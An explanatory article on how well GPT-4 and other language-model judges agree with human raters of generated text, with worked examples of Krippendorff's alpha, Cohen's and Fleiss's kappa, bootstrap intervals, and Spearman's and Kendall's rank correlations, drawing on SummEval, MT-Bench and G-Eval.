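# How reliable GPT-4 is as a judge of generated text: agreement with human raters, Krippendorff's alpha and rank correlation

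## What a GPT-4 judge is and how its scores are checked against people

A language model is a computer program that produces text in response to written instructions, called a prompt. To find out how good a model's text is, many researchers since 2023 have put the text into a prompt for a second language model, called a judge, and asked it for a score. The best-known judge has been GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

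A judge's score is useful only if it tracks the quality of the text. To check this, researchers usually have the judge rate texts that people have already rated, then report a number for how closely the two sets of ratings match. The number is often middling, such as 0.43 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It isn't obvious what a researcher can conclude from such a value.

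### Why text is hard to score

Generated text is harder for a program to grade than a multiple-choice test because it has no single right answer. Two good summaries of the same news article may have few words in common. Older automatic methods deal with this by comparing the new text with a reference, a text that a person wrote for the same task. ROUGE, the standard measure for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that the two texts share. BLEU does much the same for translations.

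In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) checked how well this works by ranking 16 summarisation systems with automatic measures and comparing the results with expert ratings. For coherence, the ranking from one common variant, ROUGE-L, correlated with the experts' ranking at only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each article had 11 reference summaries, so a shortage of references was probably not the main problem. Other variants did better, reaching 0.31 for coherence and 0.71 for factual consistency.

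The original references were also not very good. Many were bullet points from a news site that someone had pasted together, sometimes with clickbait for other articles left in. The experts gave the references 3.26 out of 5 for coherence, while a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article got 4.16.

Many requests to a chatbot, such as "write a travel blog post about Hawaii", have no reference answer. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) point out in *G-EVAL* that references for a new task are costly to collect.

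People can rate such texts without a reference, but they are slow and expensive. Fabbri and colleagues had eight people rate each of 1,600 summaries on four qualities, and paid the crowdworkers among them about $12 an hour. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) put the cost of rating the same summaries with ChatGPT at about $3.20, and estimated that human rating costs 10 to 20 times as much, or at most $64. That estimate looks much too low, because at $12 an hour, $64 pays one rater for 12 seconds per summary, which is not enough time to read the article. The real difference in cost is probably far larger, even allowing for the higher price of GPT-4.

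### Three formats of judging

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, describe three ways to set up a judge. The simplest is the single rating, where the judge receives one text and gives it a score. An invented prompt:

> Rate the summary for consistency from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). A consistent summary states only what the article supports. Give your reason in one sentence, then the score.
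>
> Article: The council will close Mill Bridge on 3 May for five months of repairs.
>
> Summary: Mill Bridge will close for good on 3 May.

The output might be: "The date is right, but the article describes a temporary closure. Score: 2."

In a pairwise comparison, the prompt would contain this summary as A and another as B, such as "Mill Bridge shuts for repairs on 3 May", and the output would be "B". Many prompts also allow a tie.

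Grading against a reference means adding a reference answer to either kind of prompt for the judge to compare against. This helps most when a question has a right answer. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes marked wrong answers to maths problems as correct, even when it could solve the same problems if asked separately. So they had GPT-4 solve each problem first, then put its solution in the judging prompt as the reference. Wrong verdicts fell from 14 out of 20 to 3 out of 20. The test covered only ten questions, and a reference written by the judge can itself be wrong.

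The choice between single ratings and pairwise comparisons depends partly on how many judgments each requires. With *n* systems there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so comparing 16 systems on 100 articles takes 12,000 pairwise verdicts but only 1,600 single ratings. However, single ratings can miss small differences between two texts, and Zheng and colleagues expect them to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

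Real prompts are longer than the one above. The pairwise prompt from Zheng and colleagues lists six things to consider, including accuracy, depth and creativity, and requires a short explanation before the verdict. The prompt from Liu and colleagues defines the quality being scored, lists evaluation steps that the model wrote beforehand, and then gives a form with a blank for the score.

They also changed how the score comes out. Models nearly always answer in whole numbers, and on a 1–5 scale one number (often 3) can dominate, which leaves many texts tied. Their fix is to weight each possible score by the probability *p* that the model gives it:

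score = *p*(1) × 1 + *p*(2) × 2 + … + *p*(5) × 5

GPT-4 did not output the probability of each score at the time, so G-Eval sampled 20 answers for each text and used the share of answers giving each score instead. If 12 of the 20 answers are 3 and 8 are 4, the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. So "the GPT-4 score" is a single answer in some studies and a steadier average of 20 answers in others.

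### Which models the name covers

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that accepts text and images and produces text. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next token (roughly, the next word) in a document. OpenAI used the same name, with additions, for several later models and released most of them in more than one dated version.

| Model | First release | Dated versions |
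| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | gpt-4-0314, gpt-4-0613 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | gpt-4-1106-preview, gpt-4-0125-preview, gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | gpt-4o-2024-05-13, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 |

There are also smaller models, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* that GPT-4.1 beats GPT-4o "across the board". A result for one of these models is therefore weak evidence about another, and readers of a study that names only "GPT-4" can't tell which model it used. Zheng and colleagues do give the version for their worked examples, gpt-4-0314, and warn that later versions may not reproduce them.

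OpenAI has withdrawn the 2023 versions of GPT-4, as its *Deprecations* page had announced, and recommends a GPT-6 model in place of the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions. GPT-4 still matters because researchers used it to make much of the published case for model judges, including the often-cited result from Zheng and colleagues that it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Anyone who cites that result to support a newer judge is relying on a test of a different model.

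### A validation study, step by step

A study that checks a judge against people has four steps. Two widely used datasets, SummEval and MT-Bench, illustrate them.

Checking a GPT-4 judge against people requires a sample of items to score. An item is a single summary in SummEval and a pair of answers to the same question in MT-Bench. Fabbri and colleagues built SummEval from 100 randomly chosen news articles, each summarized by 16 systems, for a total of 1,600 items. The systems date from 2017 to 2019, well before GPT-4.

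MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning, maths and coding. Each question has two turns, the second following up on the first. For instance, the second turn of the Hawaii question asks the model to rewrite its blog post with every sentence starting with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 itself down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. This range affects agreement, because judges can agree on a winner more easily when one answer is much worse.

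**Have people rate the items under written criteria.** SummEval's raters scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- Coherence: the sentences build into a well-organised whole.
- Consistency: the summary states only what the article supports.
- Fluency: the individual sentences are grammatical and easy to read.
- Relevance: the summary keeps the important content and leaves out the rest.

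Five crowdworkers and three experts rated every summary. The experts had all written about summarisation, two in academic papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. In a second round, the experts reviewed scores that were more than two points apart and could see each other's first-round scores. This catches mistakes but makes the final expert ratings less independent.

For MT-Bench, 58 people, mostly graduate students, each judged answers to at least 20 questions, casting about 3,000 votes in total on which answer was better. Each vote recorded only an overall preference, so the votes don't distinguish accuracy from other qualities such as creativity.

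The judge should rate the same items as the human raters, using the same criteria. For example, Liu and colleagues put SummEval's definition of coherence into their prompt almost word for word.

A GPT-4 judge's agreement with human raters needs to be compared with the raters' agreement with each other. If the judge matches the raters on 60% of items, that is poor when the raters match each other on 90%, but about as good as one could ask when they match each other on 60%.

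### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently repeated or independent ratings of the same items give the same result. A rater who gives a summary 4 today and 4 again next month is reliable on that summary. Validity is how well a rating measures what the researcher wants to measure. Two raters who both reward length will agree closely, but their ratings will be poor measures of coherence.

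SummEval contains a real case of this. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared the scores of one judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (an open model, not GPT-4), with the ratings of each of the two human panels. On average, the judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The ratings of one crowdworker correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't clicking at random. They shared some standard, but it had almost nothing to do with the experts'. Their ratings varied with the article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so they are nearly useless for comparing systems, however reliable they are. Narayanan does not conclude that the experts are right, and because only the experts had a second round, it is unclear why the two panels differ.

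Rating errors also come in two kinds, noise and bias. Noise averages out over many items, as when a distracted rater scores one summary a point too high and the next a point too low. Bias shifts scores in one direction, so if a judge adds half a point to every long answer, its average for long answers will still be half a point too high after 10,000 of them. Noise lowers agreement, so a validation study will usually detect it, but the study can miss bias that the human raters share.

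### Percent agreement and types of scale

The simplest measure of a match is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Suppose two people and a judge rate five summaries for fluency:

| Summary | Person 1 | Person 2 | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The two people give the same score to three of the five summaries, so their agreement is 60%. The judge gives the same score as each person on two, or 40%.

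Zheng and colleagues report agreement on MT-Bench as the probability that two randomly chosen raters, for example a person and the judge, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. Guessing gets 33% when ties count as a verdict and 50% when they don't, so the same percentage can be well above chance in one setup and close to chance in the other.

Percent agreement also ignores the size of a disagreement. All the mismatches in the table are by one point, but they would count just the same if they were by four. Whether that is a fault depends on the type of scale:

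- On a nominal scale the labels have no order, as with "news", "sport" and "opinion".
- On an ordinal scale they have an order, but the steps may be unequal. A fluency rating of 5 beats a 4 and a 4 beats a 3, perhaps by different amounts.
- On an interval scale the steps are equal, as with degrees Celsius.

Percent agreement treats every scale as nominal. Ratings from 1 to 5 are strictly ordinal, but researchers often treat them as interval, as they do whenever they average them. Krippendorff's alpha has a version for each type of scale. Fabbri and colleagues used the interval version for SummEval's crowdworkers and got 0.492. Narayanan used the ordinal version on the same ratings and got an average of 0.496, so the choice made almost no difference here.

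## Krippendorff's alpha and how it is calculated

The percent agreement that raters would reach by guessing depends on how many labels there are and how common each one is. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this chance agreement. Klaus Krippendorff, a communication researcher, developed it for content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts into categories.

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha in terms of disagreement:

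alpha = 1 − *D*o / *D*e

*D*o is the observed disagreement, the average difference between two ratings of the same item. *D*e is the expected disagreement, the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from all the ratings in the study, regardless of item. If ratings of the same item differ as much as randomly drawn ratings do, *D*o/*D*e is 1 and alpha is 0. If they differ more, alpha is negative, which Krippendorff attributes to systematic disagreement or sampling error.

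### A worked example

Suppose a judge and a person each label ten summaries as acceptable ("yes") or not ("no"). They agree on "yes" for four summaries and "no" for three, and they differ on the other three. Agreement is 70%, and the observed disagreement is *D*o = 3/10 = 0.300.

To get *D*e, put all 20 ratings in one pool. The four accepted summaries contribute eight yeses, the three rejected ones contribute six noes, and the three disputed ones contribute three of each, for 11 yeses and 9 noes. The chance of drawing a yes and then a no is 11/20 × 9/19. The opposite order is equally likely, so

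*D*e = 2 × (11 × 9) / (20 × 19) = 198/380 = 0.521

alpha = 1 − 0.300/0.521 = 0.42

The second denominator is 19 rather than 20 because a rating can't form a pair with itself. An alpha of 0.42 means that the judge and the person disagreed 42% less than randomly paired ratings would, not that they agreed on 42% of the summaries.

In Krippendorff's simplest example, two observers agree on six items out of ten, but alpha is only 0.095. Their 20 ratings consist of 14 zeros and 6 ones, so randomly paired ratings would agree 56% of the time.

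The same method works with more raters and with missing ratings. If an item has *m* ratings, each one forms a pair with each of the other *m* − 1, and each pair gets a weight of 1/(*m* − 1) so that every rating counts once. An item with a single rating has no pairs and is left out of the calculation. Allowing for missing ratings is useful for datasets like MT-Bench, where each person judged only some of the questions.

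However, putting a judge and a panel of people into one calculation can give a misleading result. With one judge and five people there are 15 pairs of raters, and 10 of those pairs are two people. The resulting alpha mostly measures how well the people agree with each other. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, avoid this on SummEval by counting only pairs of raters from different groups, such as a model and an expert. (Their judges were Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models, not GPT-4.)

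### Difference functions

With yes/no labels, two ratings either match or they don't. For other scales, alpha needs a rule for how much each mismatch counts, called a difference function. For two scores *c* and *k*, the functions for the three types of scale described earlier are:

- Nominal: 0 if the scores match and 1 if they don't.
- Interval: (*c* − *k*)², so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap.
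- Ordinal: count the ratings in the pool from *c* to *k* inclusive, subtract half of those at *c* and half of those at *k*, and square the result.

The ordinal rule measures distance in ranks. The distance between 4 and 5 grows with the number of ratings that are 4s or 5s, because moving from 4 to 5 passes more ratings in the ranking.

The fluency ratings in the earlier table show how much this choice can matter. The pooled ratings from Person 1 and the judge are one 2, two 3s, four 4s and three 5s.

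| Difference function | *D*o | *D*e | alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Interval | 0.60 | 1.98 | 0.70 |
| Ordinal | 4.70 | 16.67 | 0.72 |

*D*o is the same in the first two rows because the ratings in all three mismatches differ by one point. *D*e is much higher in the second row because random pairs often differ by two or three points, and the interval rule squares those gaps. A near miss therefore lowers alpha less on an interval or ordinal scale than on a nominal one, where it counts as a full disagreement.

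*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives a larger example. Five people rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles about a political challenger on a scale from 0 (sure loser) to 3 (likely winner). Ordinal alpha is 0.76 and interval alpha is nearly identical, but nominal alpha is 0.48. Most of the disagreements were by one step. If a judge gave 1s where people gave 5s, interval alpha would probably be lower than nominal alpha.

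For 1–5 ratings, the choice between ordinal and interval alpha usually matters little, as with the ratings from SummEval's crowdworkers. The right scale is less obvious for pairwise verdicts with ties. Haldar and Hockenmaier treat "A wins", "tie" and "B wins" as an ordered scale, so when a person picks B, a judge that picks A counts as disagreeing more than one that calls a tie. Treating the same verdicts as nominal will give a different alpha.

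Artstein and Poesio warn in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that being able to choose the difference function makes alpha values harder to interpret, especially when no function is the natural choice. A study needs at least to state which function it used. An alpha of 0.43 on a five-point scale could come from frequent one-point disagreements if the function is nominal, but requires some larger disagreements, or ratings that hardly vary, if the function is interval.

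### When one label dominates

Now keep agreement at 70% but make most of the ten summaries acceptable. The judge and the person both say yes to seven and differ on the other three. The pool has 17 yeses and 3 noes:

*D*e = 2 × (17 × 3) / (20 × 19) = 102/380 = 0.268

alpha = 1 − 0.300/0.268 = −0.12

*D*o hasn't changed, but *D*e has nearly halved, because two random ratings from a pool of mostly yeses will usually match. Random pairs would agree 73% of the time, slightly more than the judge and the person did.

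Agreement can be high while alpha is close to 0 or negative, which critics call the prevalence paradox. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, ask whether chance correction makes sense for conscientious raters, who are not guessing. In their toy example, each of six items has three ratings of 0 or 1. Changing one of the 18 ratings cuts alpha from 0.70 to 0.24, while percent agreement (here the average share of raters in the majority on each item) falls only from 94.4% to 88.9%. Changing one more rating lowers alpha to −0.06 but leaves percent agreement at 88.9%.

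The effect is large because only one of the six items had three 0s to begin with. The first change turned one of those 0s into a 1, so the raters no longer fully agreed on a 0 for any item. The example contained very little evidence that they could recognise a 0, and the change removed most of it.

Artstein and Poesio defend chance correction by arguing that reliability requires raters to tell the categories apart. If nearly every item belongs to one category, raters can agree on most items without doing so, and what matters is whether they agree on the rare label. They show that when two raters use the rare label equally often, chance-corrected agreement is close to the proportion of one rater's rare-label items that the other rater also gives that label. In the example above, this proportion is zero because the raters never both answered "no" for the same item.

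*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) provides a published example with a much larger sample. Three people marked each human-like behaviour as present or absent in each chatbot message. For explicit references to a relationship between the human and the AI, raters agreed 95.57% of the time, but alpha was 0.101. For claims to a personal history, they agreed less often, at 87.45%, but alpha was much higher, at 0.616. Both results measure agreement among people, not between a judge and people.

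Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the low values partly to unbalanced labels, and the degree of imbalance can be estimated from their figures. For relationship references, *D*o is 0.044, so *D*e must be about 0.049, which implies that only about 2.5% of the ratings were "present". When one person marked the behaviour as present, a second person agreed only about 12% of the time. For personal history, the same calculation gives about 21% "present" ratings, and a second person agreed about 70% of the time. People could therefore recognise claims to a personal history fairly well but mostly could not agree on what counts as a relationship reference. Alpha is correctly higher for personal history, even though percent agreement is higher for relationship references.

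Measures that don't correct for chance agreement can make a judge look very good on such data. GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09), one of the three judges in this study, had a precision of 1.00 against the majority human label for relationship references. Precision is the share of a judge's labels that are correct. Ibrahim and colleagues averaged it over the two labels, weighted by how common each label was, so the score depends almost entirely on "absent".

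So the drop in alpha is mostly what chance correction is for, and not a defect. But there are two qualifications.

A low alpha on unbalanced data is weak evidence that the raters are unreliable, because there may be too few cases of the rare label to tell. Krippendorff's *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) treats low variation as a lack of information about reliability and proposes measures of that information to report alongside alpha. A researcher can also add items likely to have the rare label, but alpha then describes the new mix of items rather than the mix the judge will rate in use.

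Alpha also may not measure what a researcher cares about. If 95% of summaries really are acceptable, two raters with a low alpha can still be right most of the time, as Artstein and Poesio acknowledge. Their labels may be enough to estimate roughly what share of summaries is acceptable, but not to find the bad ones.

Elangovan and colleagues also ask whether a disagreement between 1 and 2 should lower alpha when most ratings are 4. How much it does depends heavily on the difference function. Suppose two raters both give a 4 to nine summaries, and one gives the tenth a 1 while the other gives it a 2. Nominal alpha is 0.49, but interval alpha is 0.92 because both raters put the tenth summary far below the others.

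### Pi, the kappas and the intraclass correlation

Several older coefficients serve the same purpose as alpha. For nominal labels they share the form (*A*o − *A*e) / (1 − *A*e), where *A*o is observed agreement and *A*e is the agreement expected by chance. They differ mainly in how they model chance.

Scott's pi applies to two raters and nominal labels and, like alpha, pools both raters' ratings. In the first ten-summary example, 55% of the ratings are yes, so *A*e = 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 and pi is 0.39. Alpha is 0.42 on the same data only because its calculation excludes pairing a rating with itself. The difference disappears as the sample grows.

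Cohen's kappa also covers two raters and nominal labels, but it calculates expected agreement from each rater's own label frequencies. If the judge accepted all three disputed summaries, it accepted seven of the ten overall and the person accepted four, so *A*e = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46 and kappa is 0.44. If the judge accepted two of the disputed summaries and the person accepted the third, kappa is 0.40. Alpha is 0.42 in both cases.

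Kappa is therefore higher when the judge is consistently more lenient than the person, even if the number of summaries they agree on stays the same. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious flaw, because a systematic difference between raters is a sign of unreliable data. *Reliability in Content Analysis* (Krippendorff, 2004) sets out conditions that a reliability measure should meet and compares seven coefficients.

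Artstein and Poesio find kappa's behaviour less strange. They give the example of an optimistic and a pessimistic stock analyst, who seldom agree but whose advice deserves more trust when they do. In their view, kappa helps show how far to trust the labels that two particular raters agree on, while pi and alpha measure whether other raters would reproduce the data. Pi or alpha seems better for checking a judge meant to replace human raters, since a lenient judge will give different results from the people it replaces.

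Alpha usually differs little from a version that uses each rater's own label frequencies. When Artstein and Poesio compared the two in an annotation study with 18 people, the values never differed beyond the third decimal place. The difference matters more with only two raters, a common setup for testing a judge.

Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi to any number of raters, as long as every item has the same number of ratings. It pools the ratings, so despite its name it does not generalise Cohen's kappa. The name has caused a lot of confusion, and studies that report "kappa" for three or more raters often use Fleiss's version. On nominal data with no missing ratings, its value is nearly identical to alpha.

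The intraclass correlation, which is for numerical ratings, measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between items rather than between ratings of the same item. Interval alpha is closely related. Artstein and Poesio derive it as 1 minus the ratio of the variance within items to the total variance, and for two raters Hayes and Krippendorff equate it with the original form of the intraclass correlation. Some later forms ignore differences in the raters' average scores. A judge that scores every summary exactly one point too high would get a perfect result on those forms, as it would on a correlation, but not on alpha.

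| Coefficient | Raters | Scale | Missing ratings | Label frequencies behind "chance" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scott's pi | 2 | Nominal | No | Pooled |
| Cohen's kappa | 2 | Nominal (a weighted version allows degrees of disagreement) | No | Each rater's own |
| Fleiss's kappa | 2 or more | Nominal | No | Pooled |
| Intraclass correlation | 2 or more | Interval | In some forms | None; it compares variances |
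| Krippendorff's alpha | 2 or more | Any, given a difference function | Yes | Pooled |

Haldar and Hockenmaier chose alpha for their study of model judges because it works for all three of their benchmarks. These use yes/no labels, 1–5 scores and pairwise verdicts, and the number of human ratings per item varies. The three alpha values still aren't directly comparable, because each depends on its difference function and on how much the items vary.

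### How precise an alpha is

An alpha from a validation study is an estimate from a sample of items, and another sample would give a different value. There is no simple formula for how much it would vary, so Krippendorff recommends bootstrapping, which means drawing many artificial samples from the real one. Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff’s Alpha for coding predefined units*, describes the steps, in a version he last revised in 2016:

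1. List every pair of ratings of the same item, with the difference between them.
2. Draw pairs at random from the list, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original data.
3. Calculate *D*o from the drawn pairs, keep *D*e at its original value, and work out alpha.
4. Repeat about 20,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting values is the 95% interval.

For two raters and yes/no labels, you can calculate the interval without simulation. The table below gives intervals calculated this way for the first ten-summary example and for larger samples with the same proportions.

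| Summaries | alpha | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.42 | −0.15 to 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.39 | 0.34 to 0.45 |

Ten summaries give a very imprecise estimate of alpha. The interval reaches 1.00 because nearly 3% of the artificial samples contain no disputed summary. Even with 100 summaries, the interval runs from rather poor to fairly good agreement. Halving its width takes about four times as many summaries.

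Intervals are wide for small samples because each disagreement has a large effect. In the first ten-summary example, one more disputed pair in an artificial sample lowers alpha by 0.19. In the version where most labels are yes, *D*e is smaller, so one more disputed pair lowers alpha by 0.37. Unbalanced labels therefore make alpha less precise as well as lower. Keeping *D*e fixed probably understates this imprecision, because *D*e is itself uncertain with only three noes in the pool.

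More raters per item make the estimate of alpha more precise. For the 40 newspaper articles, Hayes and Krippendorff had 239 pairs of ratings, and an earlier version of the bootstrap gave an interval of 0.71 to 0.81 around the ordinal alpha of 0.76. They also used it to estimate the chance that the true value falls below a required minimum, which was about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for 0.80. They consider this more useful than testing whether alpha is above 0, because data can be better than chance and still be far too unreliable to use.

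I would treat that interval as somewhat optimistic. When several people rate the same article, one odd rating produces several disagreeing pairs, and drawing pairs separately ignores the connection between them. Drawing whole items avoids this problem. *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) also reports that the usual estimate and interval have substantial drawbacks at small, realistic sample sizes. The software version matters too, because the earlier algorithm behaved oddly on very sparse data, which the 2016 revision corrects, as Krippendorff notes in *Krippendorff's alpha bootstrapping implementation* (2016).

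The bootstrap gives no usable interval when agreement is perfect, because every artificial sample shows perfect agreement too. It also fails when all the ratings are identical, because *D*o and *D*e are then both 0 and the ratio is undefined. Krippendorff sets alpha to 0 by definition in this case. For example, if a judge and a person both accept all ten summaries, they have 100% agreement and an alpha of 0.

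None of these intervals accounts for the choice of human rater. If one person labelled all 1,000 summaries, the interval of 0.34 to 0.45 describes the judge's agreement with that person, and someone else's labels could give a value well outside it.

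## Rank correlation and how it differs from agreement

Alpha measures how closely two raters' scores match. Many studies of GPT-4 judges instead report a rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau, which measures only how similarly the raters order the texts. Both are 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated.

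### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Suppose three people rate five summaries, and a judge's score for each is an average of 20 answers, as in G-Eval:

| Summary | Human average | Judge | Human rank | Judge rank | Difference (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.67 | 3.9 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.67 | 2.8 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 3.1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

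Rho is based on the squared differences between the ranks, which add up to 4 here. With *n* texts and no ties,

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.80

Tau is based on pairs of texts. A pair is concordant if both raters prefer the same text and discordant if they prefer different ones. Five summaries make ten pairs. The judge reverses summaries 1 and 2 and summaries 3 and 4, so eight pairs are concordant (*C*) and two are discordant (*D*):

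tau = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2) = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60

Tau is easier to interpret than rho. Without ties, a tau of 0.60 means the judge and the people order 80% of pairs the same way. Rho can't be converted to a percentage of pairs like this, but it is more sensitive to a text that is far out of place. If the judge had put summary 1 third and left the others in order, two pairs would still be discordant and tau would still be 0.60, but rho would drop to 0.70.

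Many studies also report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Rho is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Pearson uses the raw scores, so one text with extreme scores can dominate it. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives a made-up example in which adding one outlier to noisy scores results in a Pearson correlation of 0.99 but a tau of 0.82.

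Tau is usually lower than rho on the same data. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and have a Pearson correlation of 0.50, rho is about 0.48 and tau about 0.33. A tau from one study therefore can't be compared directly with a rho from another.

### Ties

The formulas above assume that no two texts get the same score, which is rarely true of ratings from 1 to 5. For rho, tied texts share the average of the ranks they would have filled, and rho is then the Pearson correlation of those ranks. For tau, a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and the two main versions have different denominators:

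- tau-a = (*C* − *D*) / (all pairs)
- tau-b = (*C* − *D*) / √(pairs the person doesn't tie × pairs the judge doesn't tie)

In the earlier table of fluency ratings, Person 1 and the judge order seven of the ten pairs the same way and none in opposite ways. Person 1 ties one of the remaining pairs, and the judge ties the other two. Tau-a is 7/10 = 0.70, while tau-b is 7/√(9 × 8) = 0.82. Ties keep tau-a below 1 even when the two sets of ratings are identical, but tau-b can still reach 1. SciPy, a widely used Python library, computes tau-b by default.

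However, tau-b can also rise when a judge's scores become less informative. One SummEval article has 16 summaries, which make 120 pairs. Suppose the human ratings have no ties, and a judge with fine-grained scores orders 84 pairs correctly and 36 incorrectly, so tau is 0.40. Suppose rounding the scores then turns 60 pairs into ties. These are mostly close calls, and the judge had ordered only 34 of the 60 correctly, slightly better than chance. That leaves 50 correct pairs and 10 incorrect ones. Tau-a falls to 40/120 = 0.33 because rounding removed some information, but tau-b rises to 40/√(120 × 60) = 0.47.

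Something like this probably happened in G-Eval. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4's whole-number scores with probability-weighted ones, average rho on SummEval rose from 0.502 to 0.514, but average tau fell from 0.446 to 0.418. They argue that whole numbers produce many ties, which tau counts as neither concordant nor discordant, so the higher tau doesn't mean the whole-number scores are better. They also call it unfair to compare that tau with the tau of methods that rarely produce ties.

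This explanation works for tau-b but not for tau-a, and it fits the results, since tau fell on all four qualities. The evidence that weighted scores are better is weaker. Rho rose by 0.036 for relevance and 0.022 for coherence, but by only 0.006 for consistency and 0.001 for fluency. The published averages also don't match the four columns they summarise. Averaging those columns gives a rise in rho from about 0.52 to 0.54 and a fall in tau from about 0.46 to 0.44, the same directions as in the published averages.

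Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, recalculated the correlations from the GPT-4 responses and code that Liu and colleagues had released, and could not reproduce the published numbers. For relevance, they got a tau of 0.409 instead of 0.433, a gap about as large as the average effect of the weighting.

A later test with GPT-4 Turbo showed a similar difference between the coefficients. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) averaged between one and ten sampled scores per text. Averaging more samples produces finer-grained scores. It also raised the Pearson and Spearman correlations with human ratings of single texts, but tau-b hardly changed.

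Ties can also change which judge looks best. Deutsch and colleagues compared 17 automatic measures of translation quality, including a judge that prompts GPT-4 for a score. On English–German translations, this judge tied about 70% of the pairs it was asked to order, while the strongest conventional measure, Metric-X, tied fewer than 1%. The GPT-4 judge's position depended on how the coefficient treats ties:

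| Measure | Treatment of ties | GPT-4 judge's value | Its rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tau-b | Reduces the denominator | 0.322 | 1st |
| An older tau from translation contests | Counts a tie by the judge as an error, and ignores pairs that people tied | −0.367 | 15th |
| Pairwise accuracy with ties | Counts a tie as correct if people also tied the pair | 0.573 | 6th |

Deutsch and colleagues recommend accuracy, the share of pairs that the judge either orders correctly or correctly ties. For measures that almost never produce exact ties, they first choose a threshold below which a difference in scores counts as a tie. In one of their supporting examples, the human scores for six translations are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One set of automatic scores, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, gets a single pair wrong. Another, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, gives different scores to all six pairs that people tied. Tau-b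 is nearly the same for both sets (0.78 and 0.77), but accuracy is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

Accuracy should also be compared with a baseline. Human raters judged so many of the English–German pairs to be ties that a measure that scored every pair as a tie would have an accuracy of 0.534, not far below the GPT-4 judge's 0.573.

Ties can also inflate a result when correlations are averaged across sentences. If a judge gives every translation of a sentence the same score, the correlation for that sentence is undefined, and researchers usually leave it out of the average. These are often the sentences whose translations are hardest to tell apart. MaTESe, another measure with many ties, had a higher tau-b than Metric-X (0.281 against 0.270), but its average covered only 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored 0.296. Rho has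 the same problem, so researchers who average correlations should report how many they left out.

### Perfect correlation without agreement

Suppose a person and a judge rate five summaries from 1 to 5:

| Summary | Person | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |

The order is identical, including the ties, so rho and tau-b are both 1. But the judge's scores are all one point too high, so percent agreement is 0%. For interval alpha, *D*o is 1 and *D*e is 1.8, so alpha is 1 − 1/1.8 = 0.44. If the scores were all two points too high, alpha would be −0.15 and both correlations would still be 1.

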